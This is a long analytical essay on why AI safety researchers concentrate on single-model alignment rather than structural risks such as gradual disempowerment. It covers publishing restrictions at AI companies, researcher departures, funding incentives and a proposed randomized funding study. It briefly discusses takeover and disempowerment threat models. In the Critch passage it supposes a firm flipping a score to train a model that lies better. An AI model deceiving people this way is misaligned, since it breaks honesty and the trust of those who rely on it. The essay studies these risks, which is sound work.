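Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 and explained the decision in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. Brundage wrote that outsiders examined OpenAI's publications from so many angles that it had become hard to publish on every topic Brundage thought important. Brundage considered some publishing restrictions reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but found that they had "become too much". Brundage also wanted more time for industry-wide questions, and more independence, because people rightly question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. OpenAI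 did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. It moved the economists on Brundage's team under its new chief economist and the other members to other teams.

Brundage still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, especially on safety and security, but thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere. If researchers follow this advice, structural work moves to non-profits while single-system work stays at companies. A count of company papers would then exaggerate how much the field neglects structural problems.

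Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on WIRED's reporting. At least one other team member had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on harms such as job losses.

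OpenAI denied suppressing research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said economic research had expanded since the chief economist arrived. Both sides could be right, because a team can grow while its most uncomfortable findings become harder to publish.

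In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes Hitzig as writing that the company seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment for *AI safety shake-up*, though Altman had defended advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT free for more people.

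The limits at Google DeepMind also affected single-system research. Carlini, who mostly studies attacks on individual models, left because getting papers approved had become much harder. He said he had only been able to publish by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. ITdaily's summary of the Financial Times report describes delays of up to six months. Managers blocked some papers that showed Gemini in a bad light, and even some about weaknesses in other companies' systems, which might look hostile. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

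Commercial pressure can also reduce safety research of every kind. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. He said people had individually given up as OpenAI concentrated on products. Much of the work they left was presumably on single models. A company that rewards products above all else would push researchers away from both the house-selling experiment and the history project, so the balance between the two might hardly change.

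Two other well-known resignations had different causes, and neither is a clear case of a company preventing someone from studying a topic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in the same week as Hitzig with a general warning about the state of the world, and planned to study poetry. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 out of concern that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

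The later careers of those who left show what people choose once an employer's restrictions no longer bind them. Brundage planned to work on regulation, the economic effects of AI and international cooperation, much as the incentive explanation would predict. Carlini moved to another AI company, which had promised more freedom to publish, and kept working on model security. Cunningham went from studying the economy to working at METR, where the work includes time horizons and benchmark analysis, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

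## The case that researchers choose single-system work on its merits

Perhaps Carlini kept working on model security after changing companies simply because he thinks it is useful. Many safety researchers would say the same of their own projects, and they can defend the choice without mentioning grants or jobs. Most of the debate over that choice is about gradual disempowerment.

### Not knowing where to start

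A researcher can find a structural problem alarming and still have no idea how to work on it. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described being in this position in a reply to a 2025 post by Jan Kulveit about how people react to the idea of gradual disempowerment (*All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*). Marks had not read the original paper but had heard similar arguments, and could not refute the worry that people might lose control of the future even if technical alignment were solved. But Marks had many ideas about technical alignment and did not know what to do about the other problem. The technical work was going well, so Marks thought it made sense to continue, and suggested that other people consider the structural problem, if progress on it was possible.

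The original paper supports part of this reasoning. Kulveit and his co-authors stressed that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

But ideas come partly from earlier effort. A newcomer to technical alignment can build on methods, code and open questions from hundreds of people, and there is very little of this for a newcomer to gradual disempowerment. If progress on a problem is K√n, where n is the number of people working on it and K is higher for easier problems, then one more person adds about K/(2√n). With 600 people on single-system problems and 15 on structural ones, √n is about 6.3 times larger for single-system problems. If progress on either is equally valuable, an extra person would do slightly more good on structural problems even if they were six times harder, meaning K was one-sixth as large.

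The formula probably overstates the case for neglected problems, because the first few people in a new area may spend years agreeing on the question. That stage may be ending for gradual disempowerment. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes a "small but growing literature" and adds a project from the MATS training programme, mentored by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and the computer scientist David Duvenaud.

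One commenter on Kulveit's post suggested writing detailed scenarios of how a state or a democracy might change over five years. People who worried about single-system alignment once faced the same complaint that their arguments were too abstract, and they responded with worked examples of how AI could fail.

### Comparative advantage

Even a researcher who knows where to start on structural problems may be better suited to single-system work. Suppose an engineer can produce six single-system results a year or two structural ones, while a political scientist can produce one single-system result or four structural ones. If a structural result is worth twice as much as a single-system one, the engineer does more good on single-system work (6 against 4), and the political scientist does more good on structural work (8 against 1).

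This is a good reason for the engineer's choice, but it doesn't explain why the field has so many engineers. On these numbers, the field should next recruit a political scientist, who would add 8, rather than another engineer, who would add 6. The argument therefore assumes that someone else is recruiting people with the right training, but Kulveit guessed in 2025 that fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously.

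The division between the two kinds of work may also be less sharp than the example suggests. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to improve technical alignment considerably, and vice versa, because he thinks the same principles govern agents at every scale. If he is right, an engineer could study institutions without giving up work on models. Ngo presents this as a personal view, and an engineer with a working research programme would reasonably want an example of such an improvement before changing course.

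### Needing alignment in every scenario

A popular argument for single-system work is that every good future depends on it. Well-designed institutions won't help much if the AI systems inside them pursue the wrong goals. Aligned systems could also help with structural problems. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful, highly capable assistants would warn leaders where competition was heading, and that leaders could use AI to negotiate a way out.

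But if a good future needs both alignment and working institutions, the argument applies equally to both. Let a be the chance that the world solves alignment and s the chance that it solves the structural problems, and suppose the two are independent. The chance of a good future is then a × s. If a is 80% and s is 30%, raising a by one percentage point improves the overall chance by 0.3 points, while raising s by one point improves it by 0.8. If a is 20% and s is 70%, raising a helps more. So a researcher has to estimate which problem the world is less likely to solve without them, and how much they could improve the chance of solving each. Companies have commercial reasons to fix models that misbehave in front of customers, so an extra outside researcher matters less for that part of alignment.

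Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a more basic objection in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He argues that whether a technical advance in safety is beneficial depends on who uses it. For example, an AI that faithfully obeys its user can help that user write code for a dangerous AI. Companies also quickly use better control over their models to release products sooner and build better tools for their own developers, so progress on alignment nearly always brings more powerful AI closer. A dishonest firm could misuse the house-selling experiment even more directly by reversing the sign of the score to train a model that lies better.

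Critch says the post is neither for nor against any particular area, and he doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon technical work. He thinks AI arriving earlier could sometimes be safer, for instance if a long delay would let the world build up a huge stock of computing power that a new system could suddenly exploit. He advises researchers to think through who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. That rules out choosing a project just because it counts as "safety", but a researcher could follow the advice and still choose to study one model.

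David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* explains how partial progress on alignment could increase the danger. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and its owner has a large incentive to deploy it anyway. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". In his example, the owner could earn a billion dollars by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, almost all of them among people who would get none of the money. Nobody has measured whether today's research is moving the world into this stage or out of it.

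Wei Dai's argument against work on legible problems also concerns the timing of deployment. Suppose company leaders understand one problem, which would take four years to solve, but don't notice another, which would take ten. If they release the AI as soon as the visible problem is solved, work on the hidden one will be 40% complete. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in two years, work on the hidden one will be only 20% complete at release. By Dai's reasoning, the extra work may do harm, and making the hidden problem visible would be almost as good as solving it.

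Dai acknowledges Paul Christiano's counterargument that a less legible problem may have more legible ones as prerequisites. Training today's models on human feedback, for example, might teach researchers skills they will need for supervising much more capable systems. But a commenter on Dai's post cited the same technique in saying that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The commenter also distrusted any argument that people should not do something good because others might respond badly.

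Dai's argument depends on visible problems delaying release. Companies have released many models that invent facts and whose safeguards users can bypass, although they knew about both problems. Solving problems like these probably brings release forward by much less than the example assumes. The argument is stronger for a danger serious enough to make a company or government wait. The argument also favours work on illegible problems of every kind, including those that concern a single model.

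Critics of Critch argued that if an AI that nobody can steer is much more dangerous than an obedient AI in the wrong hands, research on obedience does good on balance even though some people will misuse it. Critch's argument includes no estimate of how often misuse would outweigh the benefits, so it can't show that these critics are wrong.

### Waiting for better AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that researchers should work on takeover now and leave gradual disempowerment until later, because by the time people notice an AI takeover or a coup that uses AI, it may be too late to resist, and a powerful opponent will be working against them. Gradual disempowerment would happen more slowly, so people could watch it develop, understand it better than they can today and respond with help from much more capable AI.

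Suppose better AI will make a year of structural research k times as productive, but there is a chance q that the results will then come too late to use. Waiting is the better choice if

k(1 − q) > 1.

If k is 3, waiting is better unless q, the chance of being too late, is above two thirds. AI help alone doesn't favour single-system work, because the essay also expects AI researchers to speed up alignment enormously. The argument depends on q being much lower for gradual problems than for sudden ones.

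Kulveit thinks that q is higher than people assume. The argument for waiting depends on an AI that faithfully represents you, but companies or governments will build the most capable systems and decide what those systems serve. By then, weaker AI will already have made people less necessary to those institutions. Another commenter thought "gradual" was misleading and that the process could take anywhere from months to a few years. Kulveit accepts that the scenario matters most if people do not suddenly lose control first, which partly supports those who prioritize takeover risk.

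The essay also questions how likely the scenario is, since it is unclear why a few dozen political and business leaders with truthful AI advisers would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power. Kulveit replied in the comments that the people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they control it. For instance, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say over the money. Another commenter objected that kings had not lost power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like the usual story of a violent AI takeover. A follow-up comment acknowledged that writers had also persuaded some aristocrats to give up power willingly, which is closer to what Kulveit has in mind.

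According to the essay, a future in which everyone loses influence even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a guess from rough notes written over a couple of days, but the writer also tried to make the opposing case as strong as possible. In that case, companies sell flattering AI because customers dislike hard truths. Rival countries fail to make a deal because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems, and neither AI can trust the other without an inspection. The writer found this more convincing than expected but still did not consider it a major threat.

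The essay does not recommend ignoring structural problems in general. According to the essay, one such problem is much more plausible: automation and competition could leave a small group of owners and officials in control without any of them deliberately seizing power. A researcher who accepted every argument in the essay might decide to work on that problem.

### Research or politics

Structural problems may go unsolved for lack of political will rather than knowledge, and another paper would not create that will. Google DeepMind set structural risks aside in its safety plan partly because the remedies often need new norms or institutions. One commenter on Kulveit's post argued that academic economics and political science have almost no influence on major governments' AI policies, and that governance teams inside AI companies have little influence on their employers. Another commenter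 couldn't think of a large social change that had happened the way anyone planned it.

These are reasons to doubt that research will be enough, but governments also need research to know what to do. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. The restrictions required political agreement, but politicians would not have known to negotiate them without the chemistry. *Position*, the conference version of the gradual disempowerment paper, calls for both technical research and governance for similar reasons.

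Engineers already have a discipline, system safety, which Dobbe describes as analysing a hazard across the design of the software, the people it affects, the setting where they use it, and the formal and informal rules around it. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, called the field's dominant technical agenda inadequate just as governments were starting to invest in it.

Kulveit has a different objection to leaving the problem to politics. He describes a "shell game" in which people keep moving the solution to another institution. They say that if AI takes away people's economic power, the state will redistribute income. If the state stops needing its citizens, culture and democracy will restrain it. If culture turns against human interests, the economy or the government will correct it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but Kulveit thinks a falling need for people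 could weaken all these institutions at once.

Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If a single cause drives them, that chance could be close to 30%. Someone who leaves the problem to politics needs a reason to think that political institutions will still work when the economy and culture don't. Norway's experience with oil is one such reason, though Norwegian companies and public services still needed Norwegian workers.

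### Kulveit's account of why people look away

Kulveit does not think arguments like these fully explain how researchers behave. Over about a year and a half of conversations, he noticed people "flinching" from gradual disempowerment. They followed the argument for a while, then turned to a more familiar risk or to a detail such as whether machines would replace people at giving massages. Others treated the argument as a retelling of an older scenario, such as Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI.

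Kulveit partly blames "local incentives". The founders of the leading AI companies planned around their worries about power and the technical dangers of AI. Those plans may not help much against gradual disempowerment, so Kulveit thinks it is not in a company's interest for its researchers to engage with the idea too deeply. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes future progress in biology in detail but says little about how society should work once the economy no longer needs human labour. Outside the companies, Kulveit says, careers, grants and professional networks have formed around other ideas of AI risk, and a problem that crosses several disciplines is hard to get funded. He ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is really going on.

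In *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, Gillen told Kulveit he was wrong to be "psychoanalysing" people who ignored his work. Gillen thought most of them hear a short summary, decide it is wrong and don't trust the authors enough to read further. He had read only the executive summary himself and stopped because the scenario seemed unlikely. He expected AI to advance faster, power to be more concentrated and alignment to be difficult for any goal. Even if such readers were right, they would look to Kulveit as though they were avoiding the argument for bad reasons.

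Kulveit answered that he was describing people who engaged with the argument, since most people ignore most arguments. He added that the reactions seemed somewhat specific to the kind of people who used the forum. Another commenter defended the "shell game" criticism, saying it addresses people's reasoning and requires no theory about their motives.

Gillen's explanation is simpler and probably covers more people, but it doesn't show that they judged the matter carefully, because Gillen called his own reasons weakly held and weakly considered. Kulveit's evidence has other weaknesses. He is recalling conversations in which his own idea met resistance, he did not count how many people flinched, and a listener who changes the subject could be uncomfortable, unconvinced or bored.

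A third explanation, from a commenter in the same discussion, was that work like this takes a lot of effort to read and evaluate, and that people quickly dismiss grand theories about AI and civilisation because most are bad. The commenter predicted that improving the arguments by 50% would win over few people, while a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would win over many. Kulveit replied that reading the paper's introduction takes ten minutes at most, but the commenter had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still did not find it easy. If the commenter is right, much of the neglect comes from the problem's illegibility, and researchers never compare it with their own work.

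### Whether judgement is independent of pay

Marks had many ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment, and noticed an impulse to dismiss the second problem because that would justify continuing to work on the first. Marks resisted the impulse and still called the problem important. Marks didn't mention money, but the impulse makes the judgement explanation harder to test. If people tend to think well of whatever they already work on, an employer can influence their beliefs just by giving them a project.

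Beliefs about AI risk also shape incentives. Kulveit's account implies that people who feared misaligned AI founded companies because of that fear and then hired researchers who shared it. An employee of such a company may have held the same belief for years before being paid to act on it, in which case changing the salary would not change the employee's mind.

Researchers' public statements may differ from both their beliefs and their incentives. In a comment about academic freedom, Ngo wrote that pressure on researchers makes it riskier for younger or less wealthy ones to follow the truth wherever it leads. He did not expect to become less outspoken himself. If he is right, some researchers who privately worry about structural problems keep quiet, and published opinions make the field look more united than it is.

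A sincere judgement from someone with a stake in the answer is still evidence, but weaker evidence than an independent expert's. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that single-system work does more good. An independent expert would agree 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so their agreement should raise your estimate to 80%. An expert whose career depends on such work might agree 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, so their agreement should raise your estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to find.

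If researchers became more confident in single-system work after taking a job that paid for it, the pay might have shaped their beliefs. The timing alone would not show this, because they would also have learned a lot about the work. The evidence for pay's influence would be stronger if their confidence rose before they had learned anything new, or if colleagues who had the same information but no job at stake did not change their minds.

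Researchers' willingness to accept bad news about their own work is some evidence that they choose it on its merits. Marks agreed with a critic who found that other approaches could match SHIFT, an interpretability method Marks had helped develop, if they had the same resources. But a researcher who gives up one interpretability method can move to another without leaving the field. Better evidence would be how many researchers conclude that their whole area matters less than they thought, and whether they say so before or after finding another job.

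Uneven standards would be another sign. Researchers sometimes object that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but nobody has a proven plan for aligning AI far more capable than people either. Someone who avoids the first problem because it lacks a plan, yet works on the second because it lacks one, should be able to explain the difference. A good explanation may be that many small experiments can make progress on alignment without a complete plan. If researchers without a job or grant in alignment found that explanation much less convincing than researchers with one, it would be reasonable to suspect that pay had influenced the funded group.

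## Tests that separate incentives from judgement and selection

A comparison of funded and unfunded alignment researchers would leave out everyone who never joined the field or gave up early. If the selection explanation is right, those people matter a great deal.

### Who joins and who stays

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth describes effective altruism student clubs as the main source of new alignment researchers in recent years. These clubs mostly attract undergraduates in science and engineering. Wentworth presents this as a personal understanding and gives no figures. If it's right, a typical newcomer knows how to train a model but has never studied how states treat their citizens.

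Hiring probably narrows the field further. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they looked for recruits who needed little help, and they relied above all on references from colleagues they trusted. Technical organisations strongly preferred "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Both preferences would count against a historian, even one with excellent references from professors.

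Most of the organisations expected this to change within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments and people who can invent a new line of research become more valuable. The interviews also concentrated on technical work, so a preference for experimenters is partly to be expected. A hiring preference is an incentive as well as a filter, because students who hear about it can learn to be iterators.

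### Wentworth's selection model

Wentworth illustrates selection with two imaginary graduates who join a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge. He has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's results make human survival more likely. If this happens across the field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

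The hard problem in this story is a single-system problem, and Alice ends up in governance, where many people work on structural problems. So selection for easy problems could push some people towards structural work. This selection explains the gap only if visible results are harder to get on structural problems than on single-system ones. That seems likely for the history team, but much less likely for someone running experiments on groups of agents.

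Wentworth also applies the model to companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI meets two safety thinkers and adopts the only theory of the two that is compatible with racing, without either thinker changing their mind. A theory in which racing is itself the danger would presumably be the least likely to be adopted.

Like Kulveit, Wentworth thinks people also flinch from hard problems. A third graduate, Carol, briefly sees the difficult part of a problem, sees no way to start and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, for instance by saying that the easier version is useful progress. Wentworth expects her to find another justification if someone refutes the first. This makes it very hard to test whether people flinch, since an honest judgement that the easier work is useful would look exactly the same.

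Many researchers objected to the post. One commenter drew a parallel with language models. Critics insisted for years that neural networks only imitated the surface of language, and many academics paid little attention to GPT-2, but the work that looked shallow turned out to be the way forward. Wentworth replied that the problem lay in which alignment work became popular, but made an exception for interpretability, saying it might be on track to solve the core problems given about ten times as much time. That exception is large, because interpretability made up about a third of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*.

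Another commenter thought Alice had given up too early, because the theoretical objections to her project did not rule it out. Others pointed out that long chains of abstract reasoning tend to go wrong without regular checks against reality. On that view, choosing a problem with visible results is good scientific practice, which is a version of the judgement explanation. Another commenter guessed that the incentives around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic mattered about as much as anything in the post.

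A physics doctoral student who wanted to help wrote that MATS was the only way into the field they knew of, and worried that it would lead to the kind of research Wentworth criticises. This is only one person's experience of how the field selects people. Wentworth's post assumes that the field prefers easy problems and proposes a mechanism for that preference. Wentworth also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones.

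### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different things when a researcher's circumstances change. In the table, evidence is "moderate" if it compares what researchers in other fields did, and "weak" if it consists of answers to hypothetical questions or a few cases. None of the evidence is strong, because that would require comparing AI safety researchers who differ only in their funding or job security.

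| Change | Incentives | Judgement | Selection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding becomes unconditional | Many researchers add structural work | Few change topic | Few change topic, but different people may join later | Moderate |
| A researcher gains tenure or independence | Structural work rises soon afterwards | No change at that point | Little change, because those who would have moved have already left | Moderate |
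| A researcher leaves a company | They take up topics the company discouraged | They continue elsewhere | They choose whatever uses the same skills | Weak |
| A funder opens a call on a structural topic | Single-system researchers apply in large numbers | Few apply unless the call changes their view of the problem | Most applicants already work on similar problems | Moderate |
| People report anonymously what they would rather study | Many name structural problems | Most name their current work as the most useful | Most name their current work as the best fit for them | Weak |

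Judgement and selection predict similar results in most rows. Separating them requires knowing whether researchers choose problems based on what they think is useful or on their earlier training. An engineer who considers structural work more valuable, has secure funding and still studies single models would be a clear case of selection.

### Funding without conditions

In April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, which gave scientists money for Covid research within days. They later surveyed the recipients, and 81 responded, according to a news story, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021). Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78% of respondents said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.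 They most often said they would take on more ambitious projects, work outside their usual field, or pursue hypotheses that other people considered unlikely or lacking in merit.

This figure is striking evidence for the incentive explanation, since it suggests that funding keeps most of these scientists from the work they would choose. But the respondents had all sought out an unusual new funder, and the people surveying them were campaigning for faster and freer grants. Respondents could also say they would make a bold change without having to make it. The news story describes the imagined funding as both permanent and unconstrained, so some of the 78% may have been responding to the permanence. And a virologist who wants to work outside their usual field may have immunology in mind, which is a much smaller move than going from interpretability to the study of oil states.

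*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a very different result, based on a survey of professors at 150 US institutions. Each professor considered a hypothetical grant whose size and length were set at random, then chose from a list of ways it might change their work, such as taking on riskier projects or projects less related to their current ones. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, around 15–30%, shifted the chance of choosing a given option by only one or two percentage points.

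The two surveys can both be right. Myers and Tham told every professor that the money could go to any research project, so their experiment compares unrestricted grants of different sizes and doesn't test the effect of removing restrictions. It also adds only one grant and leaves the other rewards in a professor's career unchanged. The Fast Grants question was about the funding respondents already depended on.

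Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. They estimate that the average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer. A funder offering long, modest grants would therefore attract unusually patient researchers, and might wrongly conclude that the grants made them patient.

The same problem affects the evidence on what scientists did with freer funding. Azoulay and colleagues found that the Howard Hughes investigators' research also moved in new directions, though the blogger at Nintil suspects that the reported effect on high-impact papers is too good to be true. Altogether, there is moderate evidence that freer funding makes scientists bolder, but much weaker evidence that it would move safety researchers towards structural problems.

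### Tenure, independence and leaving a company

Tenure removes one of the strongest career pressures at a known date. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. They grouped each person's papers into topics by which ones cited the same earlier work. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Nearly all kept at least one topic from before.

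Many academics would start something new in any five-year period, so tenure can't account for the whole two-thirds. The timing is stronger evidence that tenure has an effect. Publication rates changed sharply around the year of tenure whether people got it six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age or experience alone can't explain the change. After tenure, academics also produced more work that was novel for science as a whole, though fewer of their papers became highly cited. Giorgio Tripodi told Kellogg Insight that citations are an imperfect proxy for quality, and bold papers may appeal to fewer people at first.

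If AI safety researchers behave like this, security would lead them to add structural work to what they already do. A professor who spent all their time on interpretability might move a quarter of it to something else. A headcount that gives each person one label would still count them under interpretability and miss the change. The new topic could also be another single-system problem, since by this measure adversarial attacks would be a new topic for someone who had worked on lie detectors.

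The evidence from AI safety itself is only anecdotal. David Krueger and Gillian Hadfield are both professors who have worked on structural failures, but each might have done so without a secure post. Independent researchers are no better a test, because even though they have no employer, many still need the next grant and a good reputation on the forums where they publish.

The evidence on people who left companies is weaker still. Brundage's plans after OpenAI seem to fit the incentive explanation, but Brundage had already led policy research there. Neither Carlini nor Cunningham moved from single-system work to structural work. Also, someone who leaves because their employer blocked papers on a topic will tend to pursue that topic next.

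A better test would follow everyone on a safety team that a company closed, including those who were happy there. They would all lose the same employer at the same time, so researchers could compare each person's work in the two years before and after. But most would need another job quickly, and their next employer might want the same skills.

### Calls for proposals and private preferences

Fast Grants was also a call on a new topic, and it received 4,000 applications in its first week. Its founders report that 64% of recipients said the work would not have happened without the grant, and that leading scientists had been waiting for other funders' permission to redirect their existing projects to Covid. Some researchers therefore wanted to change topic but could not, which fits the incentive explanation.

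But the pandemic changed scientists' judgement of what to study at the same time as the money arrived, because work on a new virus became far more valuable. Some also already worked on related subjects. Scientists change topics less readily outside an emergency, as Myers found.

The 2026 multi-agent call could provide more direct evidence about AI safety. Someone with access to all the applications, including the rejected ones, could compare each applicant's proposal with their earlier papers. If most applicants had previously studied single models, that would suggest that the money drew them to multi-agent problems, or possibly that the call persuaded them the problem was tractable. Tracking the winners after their funding ends would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers who had moved for the money would tend to return to their old topics, while those who had changed their minds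 would look for another way to continue the new work. The call excludes purely conceptual and policy-oriented work, so even a clear result wouldn't show how researchers respond to money for problems like gradual disempowerment.

Asking people in private is cheaper. The low ratings that researchers gave to career worries in the survey by Bo and colleagues count slightly against the incentive explanation, but they concerned methods rather than problems. A more useful survey would ask two questions:

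- Which problem would you work on if your pay, publications and next job would be the same whatever you chose?
- On which problem would another capable researcher do the most good?

If a researcher who studies single models names a structural problem in answer to both questions, that fits the incentive explanation. Naming one only in answer to the second question fits selection, because the researcher prefers work that suits them even though they think someone else should work on structural problems. Naming single-system problems in answer to both fits judgement, unless years of paid work on single models formed that judgement.

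### MIRI's move to policy

The clearest example of an organisation changing direction is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It spent most of its history on technical alignment, began scaling that research back in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. By December 2025, it had a communications team and a governance team, both working towards an international effort to stop the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). MIRI still fears a misaligned AI, but it wants governments to stop the race, which is a structural problem.

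MIRI (2024) gave two reasons for changing its strategy. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. One staff member dissented, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that technical work could support regulation. Both sides were arguing about where the organisation could do the most good, which is consistent with the judgement explanation.

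MIRI's finances also fit that explanation. In an end-of-year update, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would support the new strategy. It took that risk with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI reports $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, a little over half of the goal in total.

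The reserves make the case harder to interpret because they gave MIRI almost unconditional funding. An organisation with three months of money left might have reached the same conclusion and still kept doing what its funders liked. MIRI seems to value the freedom this gave it. In comments on the fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said it wanted to avoid doing only work with a short and obvious path to results. A staff member recalled a colleague joking that they were paid a salary rather than wages because they couldn't show the value of their labour within an hour.

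MIRI's earlier theoretical research on agents was about single systems, but it was hard for outsiders to judge. MIRI thought the argument for its new strategy was much simpler and less technical, and that this might make the strategy easier to fund. So a move towards a structural problem can also be a move towards something donors understand.

MIRI's shift from technical research to policy shows less about individual researchers, because much of it came through hiring. MIRI spent 2024 recruiting and training people for the new teams. An organisation can make this shift in a few years even if hardly any of its researchers do. In that case, selection explains much of how the change happened, whatever the leaders' reasons for it.

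### A study with funding assigned at random

Most of these tests fail because nobody knows what the researchers believed beforehand or what they would have done otherwise. One study could fix both problems by following the same people for three years.

1. Recruit technical safety researchers who would accept free funding, and ask them in private how likely they think various catastrophes are and how much another capable person could do about each. Record their training too.
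2. Have outsiders who don't know these answers classify each person's projects from the past two years and estimate the share of time that went to structural problems.
3. Choose half of the group by lot. Pay their salaries and research costs for three years, with no set topic and no milestones. The others continue with their usual jobs and grants.
4. Classify everyone's projects again each year, without telling the classifiers who received the money. Repeat the questions about beliefs at the end.

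Four averages would then divide up the gap. Let W be the probability that researchers give to structural scenarios, and J the share of effort that their estimates of tractability would recommend for a capable person. Let F be the share of time that the freely funded group spends on structural problems, and C the share in the comparison group. The gap is W − C, and

W − C = (W − J) + (J − F) + (F − C).

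Suppose, using invented numbers, that W is 33%, J is 20%, F is 16% and C is 10%. Judgement would account for 13 of the 23 percentage points between W and C, because researchers think structural problems are likely but hard to do anything about. Incentives would account for 6, the difference that unrestricted funding makes. Skills, taste and habit would account for the remaining 4, which is where selection would show up among people already in the field. Real numbers would show which explanation matters most. If F and C were equal and J was far below W, that would strongly support the judgement explanation. A large rise from C to F would favour incentives, and a group that stayed well below its own J despite unrestricted funding would favour selection.

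To make the result for selection clearer, a third group could receive the same money plus six months of training and a collaborator from history or economics. If this group did much more structural work than the money-only group, a lack of skills had been holding people back; otherwise, taste or habit would be the more likely explanation. The study should also question people who left the field or were turned down by training programmes. If they had the same beliefs as current researchers but far more interest in structural work, the field had been filtering out people with that interest.

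Past rewards may have produced the beliefs behind J. The final round of questions would help test this. If free funding made people more optimistic about structural problems, even people who had spent no time on them, incentives probably caused some of what looked like judgement in the first round.

Three years may be too short to remove those incentives. Myers and Tham found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A young researcher with three years of unrestricted funding would still need a job afterward, and might sensibly spend the time on benchmark papers. The study would therefore need to report results separately for researchers with and without secure jobs. If only those with secure jobs switched problems, the pressure would be coming more from careers than from grants. Company employees would need leave with a right to return, which their employers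 might refuse.

The study would also be hard to make large enough. Suppose the share of time spent on structural work has a standard deviation across people of 30 percentage points. The study would then need about 141 people in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual significance level. Adjusting for each person's earlier projects could reduce this to about 72 per group, if past and later shares have a correlation of 0.7. The total of 144 would still be nearly a quarter of the 604 technical staff in the 2025 headcount. Funding 72 of them for three years at $150,000 a year each would cost about $32 million, somewhat less than Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its 2025 technical call.

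A funder could run a smaller version within an ordinary grant round. It would survey all applicants before announcing the results, choose by lottery among proposals its reviewers could not rank, and let the winners change topic without asking permission. If winners had to keep their original topics, the test would only show whether people finish the projects they had already chosen.
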